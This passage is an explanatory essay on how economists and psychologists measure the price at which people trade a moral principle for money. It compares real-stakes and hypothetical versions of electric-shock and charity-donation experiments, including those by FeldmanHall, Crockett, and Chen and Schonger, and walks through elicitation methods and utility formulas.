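# Hypothetical and Real-Stakes Measurement of Tradeoffs Between Morality and Self-Interest

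## Two ways to measure what a moral principle is worth to someone

Psychologists and economists have two ways to find out how much money it takes to get a person to act against a moral principle. They can ask what the person would do, or they can offer real money and see what the person does. The answers often differ, and researchers in both fields have spent decades working out why and by how much.

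A participant has £20 and can either keep it or spend it to stop a stranger in another room from receiving a series of painful electric shocks. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) presented this choice to one group as a written scenario and to another with a real £20 note and apparently real shocks. The second group kept far more of the money than the first group said they would.

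The written scenario is an example of hypothetical elicitation, in which researchers ask people what they would choose but do not carry out the choice. In incentivized elicitation, the experimenter carries out a person's choice, or one picked at random from several they made, with real consequences. Hypothetical bias is the difference between people's answers to the same question under the two methods.

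When the consequence is pain, researchers often stage the harm. In the experiment behind *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, participants were told that one of their choices between money and shocks would be picked at random and carried out, but a confederate of the experimenters played the person who would receive the shocks. Such a study still counts as incentivized if participants believe the instructions, but the choices are hypothetical for anyone who doesn't.

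### Why economists pay and many psychologists do not

Economists have long distrusted questionnaires. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, traces the practice of paying participants according to their choices to Wallis and Friedman's 1942 attack on hypothetical choice menus. By the end of the 1950s, most experimental economists paid participants this way. Vernon Smith supplied a theory for the practice in 1976. He wrote that without money, the values people attach to moves in an experiment are likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs", where transactions costs are roughly the effort of working out an answer. He proposed attaching a known sum to each action, large enough to outweigh whatever else participants might care about.

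Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, give four reasons why economists pay participants. Economists believe that payment makes answers less variable. Money is easier to measure out than other rewards, and people keep wanting more of it. Most important, economic theories are mostly about people maximizing something, so a payment scheme turns the theory into an experiment almost directly. Psychologists seldom have a single theory of that kind, and they tend to assume that participants are cooperative and want to do well anyway. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed ten years of the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* and found that only 48 of the 186 studies that could have paid participants by results did so (26%), even though the journal is unusually close to economics.

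Much of this has little to do with morality. Payment may well make people work harder at a problem that has a right answer, but someone deciding whether to let a stranger suffer for £20 doesn't face a hard calculation. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, separates the two cases and argues that where people already know what they prefer, payment can help the researcher only by discouraging them from misreporting it. Smith's theory also fits moral choices awkwardly, because it requires money to outweigh all other motives, and here the other motive is what the researcher is trying to measure.

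Researchers still have a good reason to pay participants. Someone who answers a hypothetical question with "I would never do that" gives up nothing and may enjoy looking principled, to the experimenter or to themselves. But hypothetical questions let researchers ask about sums as large as a million pounds. Gneezy would keep payment as the default and drop the rule that unpaid experiments are worthless. That seems about right for this subject, because nobody can afford to make some of the most interesting offers.

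### Absolute rules and exchange rates

Suppose each option gives the chooser an amount of money *m* and causes an amount of harm *h* to someone else. There are two simple ways to rank such options.

Under lexical priority, a person chooses the option with less harm *h*, however much money is at stake. They compare the money *m*, and take the larger sum, only if the harm is exactly equal. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only between words with the same first letter. Psychologists study a similar idea called "sacred values", which *The price of your soul*, a brain-imaging study, defines as values for which people resist trade-offs, particularly against material incentives.

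Under a weighted tradeoff, the chooser adds everything up:

U = money − w × harm

Here *w* is the amount of money that makes up for one unit of harm. A person stops choosing the moral option when the extra money exceeds *w* times the extra harm. That product is the switching price.

If the harm is ten shocks, someone with a *w* of £4 per shock has a switching price of £40, so they turn down £39 and take £41. Someone with a *w* of £50,000 per shock has a switching price of £500,000. In any laboratory, this person would appear to refuse on principle, but they would accept a large enough offer. A chooser with lexical priority has no switching price. No value of *w* can represent this, because anyone with a *w* would accept an offer one pound above *w* × harm.

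| Offer for ten shocks | w = £4 per shock | w = £50,000 per shock | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| £50 | takes it | refuses | refuses |
| £200 | takes it | refuses | refuses |
| £600,000 | takes it | takes it | refuses |

Psychologists usually write the weighted version a little differently. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the value of the harmful option as

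V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how averse the person is to causing harm. Setting V to zero gives the exchange rate, *w* = κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, a κ of 0.2 means 25p per shock, a κ of 0.8 means £4, and a κ of 0.99 means £99. Absolute refusal appears only at the limit, κ = 1, where money drops out of the formula. Since real people waver, Yu and colleagues add a second equation that turns V into a probability of choosing the harmful option, 1/(1 + e^(−βV)), where a larger β means a more consistent chooser. The switching price is then the point where that probability passes one half.

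Suppose a participant refuses every sum on a list that stops at £200. The last two columns of the table are identical up to that point, so the refusals fit an absolute rule and a very high price equally well. Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, call such a person "observationally deontological", where "deontological" refers to an ethics based on duties rather than outcomes. Their model allows for people whose moral motive is infinitely strong, but it can produce refusal at every listed price without them. The formula also doesn't have to count every pound equally. If the millionth pound means less to someone than the first, their switching price rises, and if extra money eventually means nothing to them, they may have no price even though they are weighing the principle against money.

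One sincere acceptance shows that a person does not give lexical priority to avoiding that harm, but no number of refusals on a finite list shows that they do. A researcher who cannot offer more money can reduce the harm instead. Someone with a *w* of £500 refuses £200 for one shock, but if the shock is made a tenth as bad, their price falls to £50, well within the list. Someone with lexical priority refuses £200 even for a pinprick. It is hard to believe that many people would. If they would not, lexical priority in its pure form is doubtful, and only a narrower rule that covers serious harms would remain plausible.

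### Three ways to ask for a price

Bénabou and colleagues offered participants a choice between cash and a €350 donation to a tuberculosis charity in India, enough to treat five patients and so save one life on average. This choice can take three forms.

In direct elicitation, the participant makes a single choice between a fixed €100 for themselves and the donation, and the experimenter carries it out. This is easy to understand, but the researcher learns only whether the person's switching price is above or below €100.

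A price list repeats the same choice with a different amount of cash each time. Bénabou and colleagues used 21 rows, from €0 to €200 in steps of €10, and participants chose cash or the donation in each. The experimenter then drew one row at random and carried out the participant's choice. The row where someone changes from donation to cash gives their switching price to within €10.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which carries the names of the three researchers who published it in 1964, gets the number in one go:

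1. The participant names the sum above which they would take the cash.
2. The experimenter draws a sum at random.
3. If the draw is higher than the named sum, the participant receives the amount drawn and there is no donation. Otherwise the donation goes ahead and the participant receives nothing.

In the third step, participants who take the cash receive the amount drawn, not the amount they named, so naming a high figure cannot raise their pay. It only changes which draws they accept. Suppose a woman's true switching price is €65 and the draw comes from the same 21 sums as in the list. If she says €65, she gets what she prefers at every draw. If she says €125, the donation goes ahead at draws of €70, €80 and so on up to €120, although she would rather have the cash. Those draws leave her worse off by €5, €15, €25, €35, €45 and €55, an average loss of €8.57 over 21 equally likely draws.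 If she says €35, she takes the cash at €40, €50 and €60 when she would have preferred the donation, and loses €2.14 on average. Any answer other than her true price either leaves her worse off on average or makes no difference.

The price list works for the same reason. Only one row will count, and an answer in one row has no effect on the others, so the best plan is to answer each row as if it were the only one. This assumes that people consider the rows one at a time, and Bénabou and colleagues cite several experiments suggesting that they do. With a single direct offer, the person only has to decide whether to accept it.

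All three methods should therefore agree, provided that participants care only about the outcomes of their choices. Bénabou and colleagues tested this with a morally neutral good, a €35 voucher for the university's online shop. Among 366 participants, 29.8% preferred the voucher to €10 on a price list and 25.3% did so when €10 was the only amount offered, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The condition matters more for moral choices, where a participant who also wants to look good may be willing to give up €8.57 to seem twice as principled as she is. In a questionnaire, which has no draw and no payment, she can exaggerate just as much without losing any money.

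### Four questions in one

Researchers studying whether it matters if the stakes are real have asked at least four different questions, and answering one often doesn't help answer the others.

The most common test is whether average answers differ between hypothetical and real choices, usually made by separate groups. Fitzgerald calls a difference in averages "classical hypothetical bias" and cites a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth in which 26 of 36 such comparisons, across many kinds of tasks, found that hypothetical stakes shifted the typical response on at least one measure.

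Whether the share of absolute refusals differs between the two methods is a separate question. Suppose half the participants turn down £100 on paper and half turn it down in cash, so there is no bias at that price. If everyone who refused on paper also refuses £200, but everyone who refused in cash accepts before the offer reaches £200, then half the participants would count as absolute refusers on paper and none would in cash. Anyone studying lexical priority needs to compare these shares, because a difference in means does not reveal them.

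Predictive validity is how well a person's hypothetical answers forecast that same person's real choices. If everyone's hypothetical price is double their real one, the average is badly wrong, but the answers still rank people perfectly. Conversely, half the participants may refuse under each method even though everyone who refuses hypothetically accepts real money. To measure predictive validity, a study needs both answers from the same people, which rules out designs like that of FeldmanHall and colleagues, with a separate group for each method. But people who are asked twice may stick to their first answer just to be consistent.

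Last, a researcher may want to know whether an experimental treatment has the same effect under both methods. Suppose the treatment is telling participants the stranger's name. Fitzgerald writes the general case as

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

leaving out the error term. Y is the outcome, D is 1 for people who get the treatment, and S is 1 for people whose stakes are hypothetical. The treatment effect is β₁ with real stakes and β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical ones, so β₃ is the bias that counts. To put invented numbers on it, say the name raises refusals from 40% to 60% when the money is real, and from 90% to 95% on paper, where there was hardly any room left to rise. The average gap between the methods is 42.5 percentage points. The bias in the treatment effect is minus 15, and nobody could have worked it out from the average gap.

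Gneezy suspects that real money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so unpaid studies would be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the name makes people kinder. Fitzgerald is more cautious, and re-analyzed three experiments that varied both the stakes and a treatment. In one, people dividing €5 with a stranger gave over nine percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The bias in the effect of a change in framing was larger and in the opposite direction, though the estimate was imprecise. In the other two experiments, the bias in the treatment effect was indistinguishable from zero. These results show that researchers should not infer bias in a treatment effect from bias in how people behave overall, or the reverse, but they don't show that treatment effects usually change, and Gneezy's rule of thumb could still be a decent one.

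The same distinctions matter to people who build AI systems. Preference learning means fitting a model of what people value to their choices, ratings or comparisons. Estimating κ from someone's decisions about money and shocks is a small example. AI developers do this on a much larger scale by collecting human comparisons between outputs and training a reward model on them. The reward model then scores new outputs to guide the AI system's training. The people making the comparisons usually give up nothing whichever output they favor, so most of this data is much more like questionnaire answers than like choices with the £20 note at stake.

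## Electric shocks for money

The experiment with the £20 note only works if participants believe it is real, so FeldmanHall and colleagues worked hard to convince them. They recruited volunteers in Cambridge for what they called a study of economic decisions, so that nobody would arrive thinking about morality. Each volunteer met a second person who appeared to be another participant but worked for the experimenters. Both signed consent forms for giving and receiving electric shocks. The experimenters then explained that the volunteer came from a panel of "Deciders" and the other person from a panel of "Receivers".

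The decider first sat in the receiver's chair, took a single low-level shock on the wrist and rated the pain. The average rating was 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 10. The decider then moved to another room, received a real £20 note and began the first of 20 rounds:

1. The screen showed the number of the round and how much of the £20 was left.
2. The decider thought for three seconds, then moved a cursor to spend anything from nothing to £1. Spending nothing meant the strongest shock for the receiver, spending £1 meant no shock, and sums in between bought a weaker one.
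3. After a short wait, while the computer supposedly sent the choice to the other room, the decider watched the receiver's hand react on what looked like a live video feed.
4. The decider rated how distressing this was to watch.

The video was in fact a recording of the confederate, who had received real shocks beforehand. After the last round, the decider pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number between 1 and 10, so someone who had kept everything could take home up to £200.

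A separate group of 26 people read a short description of the same situation, including the £20, its possible multiplication and the "painful but harmless" shocks. They answered one question about whether they would spend the £20 to prevent any shocks to the other volunteer or keep the money at the other volunteer's expense.

FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 other people to predict how future participants would behave. Of these, 74% thought that participants would hold back more, and so keep less money, when the shocks were real than when they only imagined them. (This was a forecast about other people, and forecasts of one's own conduct are a separate matter.)

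The results were the opposite of what they expected. The 20 people in the real task kept £12.52 on average, while the 26 who read the scenario said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the real task kept some of the money, but only two people in the scenario group (7%) said they would keep any.

The real deciders gave up £7.48 of their £20 on average, which is over a third. The money they kept was multiplied, and if every whole number from 1 to 10 was equally likely, each pound was worth £5.50 on average. They therefore gave up about £41 in expected winnings and kept about £69. A purely selfish person would have kept all £20, while someone who gave sparing the receiver absolute priority over money would have spent it all. Nobody spent it all, so none of the 20 deciders had an absolute rule against causing this sort of pain, assuming they believed the setup.

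The simplest weighted tradeoff does not fully fit these results either. If every extra penny removed the same amount of pain, someone with a fixed price per unit of harm would spend the whole £1 in every round or nothing in any. A mixture of such people could produce an average of 37p per round, but all 20 kept something, so at least some must have spent only part of their money, either by dividing the £1 within a round or by spending more in some rounds than in others. They may have been more bothered by the worst of the pain than by the rest, or they may have liked a compromise that let them earn money and still feel decent.

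### Did the deciders believe it?

Afterwards the deciders rated their belief in the setup from 1 (complete belief) to 8 (none). FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who scored above the midpoint, and the remaining 20 had an average rating of 1.85. The 15 most convinced, who scored 1 or 2, kept £11.75 on average. This implies that the other five kept about £14.83 on average, so people with a few doubts may have been somewhat greedier. But £11.75 is far above £1.53, so disbelief cannot explain much of the gap unless people lied about their doubts.

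Participants may have lied about whether they believed the shocks were real. FeldmanHall and colleagues argue that anyone who kept the money because the shocks seemed fake would have wanted to say so, to avoid looking immoral. This is plausible, but someone who believed in the shocks and kept the money anyway had the same reason to claim doubts. Excluding such people would make the real-stakes group look kinder than it was, and so understate the gap between real and hypothetical choices.

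Their other check is weak because it included only 20 people. They found no significant correlation between disbelief and money kept (r = 0.28), but the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.2 to 0.6. They also worried about participants who knew of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which the shocks were fake. Of the six who did, one had thought of Milgram during the briefing, assumed that researchers could no longer deceive people that way, and concluded that these shocks must be real.

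### Where the gap opened

FeldmanHall and colleagues suspected the written scenario gave too little detail. In a second study, they tried three more detailed versions, all hypothetical, and compared the results with those from the two groups they already had.

| Version | People | Form of the choice | Met the receiver and felt a shock | Money and apparent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short scenario | 26 | One written question | No | Imaginary |
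| Enriched scenario | 63 | Written, with more detail | No | Imaginary |
| Trial-by-trial | 18 | 20 rounds on a computer | No | Imaginary |
| Near-real | 15 | 20 rounds on a computer | Yes | Imaginary |
| Real | 20 | 20 rounds, with video | Yes | Real |

The average amount kept rose with each step from the short scenario to the near-real version, and each increase was statistically significant. It hardly changed between the near-real and real versions (p = 0.91). So nearly all of the £11 gap arose between versions in which the money and the shocks were imaginary.

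The people who read the scenario answered a different question from the people with the £20 note, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of hypothetical bias. One difference was the response format. The scenario group gave yes-or-no answers, which were converted into pounds. Their average of £1.53, with a standard deviation of £5.43, is what results if two of the 26 say they would keep the whole £20 and the other 24 say they would keep nothing.

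Suppose a woman would ideally keep £8 and spend £12 on weaker shocks. She can do that in the laboratory, but the written scenario makes her choose between keeping £20 and keeping nothing, and she would probably give it all up. A group of 26 people like her would average £8 in the laboratory and zero in the written scenario, even if they were perfectly honest about what they would do. The difference in format distorts the contrast between 100% and 7% even more. To count as keeping nothing, a participant making real decisions had to move the cursor all the way to £1 twenty times in a row, whereas a reader had to give one virtuous answer.

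But rounding can't be the whole explanation. The real deciders kept £12.52 on average, which is closer to £20 than to nothing, so if people with those preferences had faced the all-or-nothing question, many would presumably have rounded up and kept everything. The format could produce the full gap only if people also find a compromise tempting, so that those who would never choose maximum shocks for £20 are comfortable choosing moderate shocks for £12. This is quite likely part of the explanation, but we can't check, because no group faced the all-or-nothing question with real money.

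Vividness also seems to matter in its own right. The trial-by-trial and near-real versions had the same 20 rounds and the same cursor. The near-real version added only a meeting with the receiver and a sample shock, and people kept more money even though they had shaken hands with the person who would be shocked. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people who read a bare scenario have little to go on except the duty not to hurt anyone, and that a more detailed situation also lets them feel the attraction of the money.

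Another possible explanation is that people expected different amounts of pain. The sample shock was weak, and most people found it uncomfortable rather than terrible. Someone who only reads about "painful electric shocks" might imagine something much worse. If so, the richer versions partly changed people's beliefs about how much harm was at stake, without changing the weight they gave to harm. Because *w* multiplies the pain a person expects, someone with the same *w* on the page and in the laboratory can still set a different price in each.

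Only the step from near-real to real changed the stakes, and it also replaced a blank blue screen with the video of the hand. The two averages differed by about 20p, but a non-significant difference between groups of 15 and 20 people does not show that the groups were equal. If the near-real answers were about as spread out as the real ones, the data would be compatible with a true difference of roughly £3.30 in either direction, so real stakes might have made people noticeably more selfish or noticeably kinder. It is safe to conclude that the stakes account for well under half of the original £11.

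The groups may have differed in other ways, since FeldmanHall and colleagues do not report assigning people at random. Women made up 18 of the 26 people in the scenario group and 9 of the 20 in the real task, but the result held after adjusting for this. People in the real task had also signed up for a study of economic decisions, while the scenario described a psychology experiment, and the word "economic" may have made keeping the money feel more acceptable. FeldmanHall and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the effect is too large for this difference to explain all of it. That is probably true of an £11 gap, though the same argument would not work for a gap of £2 or £3.

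### The same people, asked both ways

A better test of whether real stakes matter is to have the same people play the same 20 rounds twice, once for real and once in imagination. FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues did this with 14 people in a brain scanner in *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, after excluding four others who doubted the setup. The participants kept £15.77 when the task was real and £14.45 when it was imaginary.

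The £1.32 difference was in the expected direction and statistically significant (p = 0.025), with a plausible range of about 20p to £2.50. That range is well within the margin of error of the near-real comparison, so the two results agree. This task probably has some hypothetical bias, about an eighth as large as the gap between the note and the written scenario.

The scanner study also offers rare evidence on whether imagined choices predict real ones. FeldmanHall and colleagues don't report how closely each person's imagined and real choices matched, but their averages, standard deviations and test statistic together imply a correlation of about 0.83. With 14 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.95, though even 0.55 would be respectable for a psychological measure. Some of the agreement may come from people repeating their earlier choices to be consistent, which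 would also have shrunk the £1.32. Still, asking these 14 people to imagine the decision in 20 graded rounds could have predicted well which of them would keep the most real money.

People in the scanner who only imagined the money kept £14.45, more than the £12.52 that people in the earlier experiment kept when the money was real. Differences between small groups of volunteers can easily be larger than the effect of the stakes, which is a good reason to distrust any single comparison between groups of this size.

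The brain images showed considerable overlap between real and imagined choices, including activity in the insula, which researchers associate with empathy for pain. Imagined choices involved more activity in the hippocampus and other regions that people use to picture scenes and future events, while real choices involved more activity in the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things. Yet participants rated the two versions as equally distressing, and FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that the amygdala activity may have reflected how much the choice mattered. A later review, *Differences in Behavior and Brain Activity during Hypothetical and Real Choices* (2016), concludes that hypothetical tasks often give an incomplete picture of the brain circuits involved in real choice. This matters a great deal to neuroscientists but less to someone who wants to know a switching price,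 since people can make nearly the same choice through somewhat different brain processes.

### The price of a stranger's pain

Neither experiment measured how people value a stranger's pain compared with their own. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues measured both on the same scale in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014). The University of Oxford's public summary, *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 160 people to be deciders or receivers, 80 of each, and told no one who their partner was. Everyone took shocks matched to their own pain threshold, so the deciders knew what they were trading. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, knowing that the choices would remain secret.

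A typical choice was between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. Taking the larger sum meant accepting three extra shocks for £5, or about £1.67 per shock. The decider always got the money, but the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices, delivering the shocks to a real person.

From the pattern of choices, Crockett and colleagues estimated how much money made up for one shock:

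| Who gets the shock | Paid to prevent one shock | Demanded to add one shock |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 20p | 30p |
| A stranger | 40p | 50p |

Most people put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, which Crockett and colleagues call "hyperaltruism". The result surprised them because in most theories of altruism, people may care about others, but never more than about themselves.

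The prices are also very low. At 50p per shock, the average decider would give a stranger ten painful shocks for a little over £5. These choices look generous compared with what people do to themselves for money, but callous compared with what people usually say when asked about hurting others for money.

The same goes for the contrast with the £20 experiment, whose participants have the worse reputation. Preventing one shock there cost £1, or £5.50 in expected winnings, so someone who valued a stranger's shock at 40p would have kept all the money. The deciders in Cambridge gave up about £2 of expected winnings per round. They had met the receiver and were watching the receiver's hand, and the shocks may have been stronger or weaker, so this comparison is rough. But it suggests that they were no more selfish than Crockett's hyperaltruists, and looked bad only in comparison with 24 people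 who had said they would give up everything.

### How firm the prices are

In the table, people demand more to add a shock than they would pay to prevent one. A follow-up, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), accounts for this by extending the formula V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs. The extended formula has two values of κ for each person, one for their own pain and one for the stranger's. It also multiplies any loss, whether less money or more shocks, by a factor λ (lambda) that expresses how much more losses count than gains.

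When someone earns money by adding shocks, the shocks are what gets worse, so V reaches zero at a price per shock of

λ × κ/(1 − κ)

When someone pays to remove shocks, the money is what gets worse, and the price per shock is

κ/(1 − κ) ÷ λ

The price for adding a shock is therefore λ² times the price for preventing one. The prices for the stranger's pain, 50p and 40p, give a λ of about 1.12, and those for the decider's own pain, 30p and 20p, give about 1.22. The asymmetry is fairly mild, but it means that a person's exchange rate between money and pain depends on which outcome counts as the starting point, even with real shocks and in the same session.

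With these additions the model correctly predicted about 85% of the choices people made. Crockett and colleagues then showed that a drug can change the price people put on a shock. They gave some participants a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, and others a placebo. On the placebo, people valued a shock at 35p for themselves and 44p for a stranger. On citalopram the figures were 60p and 73p, although the drug did not change their pain thresholds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most participants were following a rule against hurting people for money, because someone following that rule would refuse any amount, with or without the drug. The figures are averages, though, so some individuals may have had such a rule.

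In a second experiment, participants who took levodopa, which raises dopamine, did not value the stranger's pain significantly more than their own, whereas the placebo group did. This finding is less certain because a direct test showed no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on hyperaltruism.

Hyperaltruism itself has replicated fairly well. The placebo groups in both drug experiments showed it, as did the 63 participants in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017). These participants accepted or rejected offers of money combined with a shock, and the experimenters carried out some of the choices on them and on the next person to take part. Participants accepted fewer offers when they would get the money and the other person would get the shock than when they would get both.

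Participants were least willing of all to take a shock themselves so that the other person could earn money. Someone who simply cared more about strangers than about themselves should have readily accepted these offers. The people who were most reluctant to profit from a stranger's pain were also no more willing than others to take shocks for a stranger's profit. Charitable donations also suggest that people did not simply care more about strangers than about themselves. Crockett's participants in 2014 could donate some of their winnings at the end, and gave away 20% on average.

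People required more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Crockett and colleagues suggest that they may have been cautious because they knew how bad a shock felt to them but not how bad it felt to someone else. They had found that people took longer to decide for the stranger, and that the most altruistic people slowed down the most, as one would expect if they were unsure. Volz and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. Their participants were about as careful when the other person got both the shock and the money as when they kept the money themselves. If guilt about profiting explained the caution, these choices should have differed. The difference was close to significant (p = 0.06), so guilt may still play some part.

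The effect also depends on whether the money is a gain or an avoided loss. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found hyperaltruism among 80 people when extra shocks brought in extra money, but not when extra shocks reduced a loss. They found the same in a preregistered study of 46 people on a placebo, who were also less inclined to describe the task as harming someone when they stood to lose money. A given sum is worth the same in both versions, but participants seem to have weighed a stranger's pain more heavily when the trade felt like hurting someone for profit than when it felt like protecting what they had.

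Zhang and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about whether it is acceptable to harm some people for a greater good. Those who found this more acceptable put less extra weight on the stranger's pain in the task. The relationship was modest, but here people's general statements about harm were consistent with the trades they made.

### The shock task without any shocks

If vividness and response format explain most of the gap in the £20 experiment, people who answer dozens of priced, hypothetical choices should behave much like people in the laboratory. Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020) roughly tested this prediction in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, giving an online version of Crockett's task to two samples of Americans, of 113 and 212 people. Participants imagined shocks about as bad as a painful injection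 at the doctor's. The researchers told them that nobody would receive a shock and that their choices would not affect their pay.

In this setting, participants could have looked principled without giving up any money. But when the stranger would get the shocks, they chose more money and more shocks in 54% of choices in the first sample and 58% in the second. By contrast, only 7% of people said on paper that they would keep the money in FeldmanHall's study. The percentages for shocks depend on the offers, and the researchers deliberately included tempting ones to find out how much money people required to accept more shocks for the stranger. Still, a person who refuses to hurt anyone for money would refuse those offers too.

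Participants were also hyperaltruistic, choosing the less painful option more often for the stranger than for themselves (46% to 37% in the first sample and 42% to 37% in the second). There is little sign that this difference is larger online than in the laboratory, which would be expected if people exaggerate their concern for strangers when the stakes are hypothetical. The average values of κ imply that participants priced a stranger's shock at about 1.4 times their own in the first sample and 1.2 times in the second, though the difference in κ was not significant in the second. With real shocks, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2 in Crockett's 2014 experiment and about 1.3 in the placebo group of the citalopram experiment.

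These ratios are rough, and they compare American online workers with volunteers in British laboratories. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues had no real-stakes group of their own. Measuring the bias properly would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to real or imaginary shocks, with identical offers. The online answers were at least related to how much effort people would make for others. In another task, the same participants could earn real money for a stranger by ticking boxes on a screen as fast as possible. Those who had been more reluctant to give a stranger imaginary shocks were more willing to do this work (a correlation of 0.3).

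The real and imaginary versions might also come out alike because any one real choice was unlikely to count. Crockett's deciders made at least 150 choices and knew that only one would count, so each choice had less than a 1% chance of hurting anybody or paying anything. A decider who thought about it that way faced a nearly hypothetical question.

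## Donations that may never be carried out

Crockett's deciders knew that each of their choices had less than a 1% chance of being carried out, but Crockett and colleagues did not vary that chance. In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) made it the main variable. Economists call it the implementation probability. Chen and Schonger set it at different levels for different groups and told people their level before they decided.

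Their laboratory experiment took place in Zurich. Participants aged 18 to 30 had 20 Swiss francs each (10 in one classroom session) and decided how much to give to Doctors Without Borders:

1. The experimenters demonstrated a wheel with 16 numbers and a paper shredder, and opened the shredder's bin so that everyone could see it really destroyed the paper.
2. Each participant learned their own implementation probability, which was either 15/16 or 3/16.
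3. They marked a donation on a sheet of paper and sealed it in an envelope.
4. The experimenters spun the wheel. They shredded some envelopes unread, opened the others and paid out the money accordingly.

If an envelope was shredded, the charity received a fixed sum whatever the participant had written. The sum was zero for some participants and the full amount for the rest. Nobody else ever found out what the participant had written on a shredded sheet, so a generous figure could not help the charity, impress the experimenters or contribute to science.

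The drawback is that Chen and Schonger lost most of their data. They had 264 participants but opened only 71 envelopes. Since the wheel decided which envelopes they opened, those 71 should be a fair sample of what people wrote.

People with a 15/16 chance of having to pay gave 25% of their money on average, and people with a 3/16 chance gave 38%. The result is uncertain because there were so few envelopes. The difference is significant only at the 10% level in a regression, although a comparison of medians gives p = 0.04.

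For the much larger online experiment, Chen and Schonger recruited 902 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers first typed out three paragraphs, so that few would quit after putting in that effort. They could then split a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. The chance that their decision would count was 100%, 67%, 33%, 5% or 1%. Average gifts rose as the chance fell, from 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it almost certainly wouldn't.

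Chen and Schonger describe this as a 33% increase. They fitted a straight line through all the groups, which drops by about 7 percentage points as the implementation probability rises from 0 to 1, and compared that drop with the average gift of 23%. Comparing only the two extreme groups gives an increase of 50%, as in the laboratory. The slope is significant at the 5% level, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points. The implementation probability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in what people gave.

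### Why the chance should make no difference

It isn't obvious why people would be more generous when they probably won't have to pay, since the charity probably won't receive anything either. When the chance that an envelope counts falls from 15/16 to 3/16, the participant becomes five times less likely to lose an extra franc and the charity becomes five times less likely to receive it, so giving that franc is no better a deal than before.

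In the language of expected utility, a participant who gives *d* francs gets

V(d) = p × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(20 − k, k)

where *p* is the implementation probability, *k* is the fixed sum the charity receives if the envelope goes into the shredder, and *u* is how much the participant values a given split between themselves and the charity. The second term does not contain *d*, so nothing the participant writes can change it. The first term is multiplied by *p*, which makes it smaller without moving its peak. The best gift is therefore the same at every probability above zero. This holds for misers, for altruists and for people who hate inequality, as long as they care only about outcomes.

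Expected utility describes real people rather badly, so Chen and Schonger also prove the result from a weaker assumption called first-order stochastic dominance. Roughly, it means that if you replace one prize in a lottery with one you like better and keep the chances the same, you like the new lottery better. The proof is in their *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?* (2022). Suppose a woman would rather write 5 francs than 10 when the chance is 15/16. She must like the result of giving 5 at least as much as the result of giving 10, because otherwise writing 10 would get her a better prize with the same chance, and she would prefer to write 10. Writing 5 is then also at least as good as writing 10 when the chance is 3/16, since the two lotteries still differ only in that one prize. The assumption also allows for people who exaggerate small probabilities, as in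 cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice.

Chen and Schonger show that someone who gives duty lexical priority over outcomes doesn't change her donation either as the probability *p* that it is carried out varies. If her duty is to give at least 5 francs, she rules out every smaller gift at any probability, then chooses the outcome she likes best from the remaining gifts. The theorem applies again to that choice. A person who puts avoiding harm before money behaves the same way, because the less harmful option carries less expected harm at every *p* above zero.

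That leaves people who weigh duty against outcomes. To them, deciding to give has value in itself, even if the envelope is shredded and the donation is never made. This value stays the same as the expected cost of giving falls, so they give more when the donation is less likely to be carried out. If the results are right, some participants had a motive beyond outcomes and were willing to trade it for money.

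At least 9% of the online workers would have given a different amount at a probability of 1% than at 100%, because the average gift rose by 9 percentage points and nobody's gift can change by more than 100% of the money. The same reasoning gives at least 13% in the laboratory. Both figures ignore sampling error. The true shares could be far higher, but each person saw only one probability, so the experiments cannot rule out that many of the rest have absolute duties.

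### A principle that gets cheaper

Two invented examples show how strong this effect could be. In the first, a woman has £20. She values each pound she keeps at £1, and she values having decided to give *d* pounds at 4 ln *d*, whether or not anyone carries the decision out. Leaving out the part she cannot influence, she maximizes

p(20 − d) + 4 ln d

Giving another pound costs her *p* on average and brings her 4/*d* in satisfaction, so she gives until the two are equal, at *d* = 4/*p*. She gives £4 if the decision is certain to count, £8 if the chance is one half, and the whole £20 if the chance is one in five. Anyone who saw only the last decision might think she was exceptionally generous.

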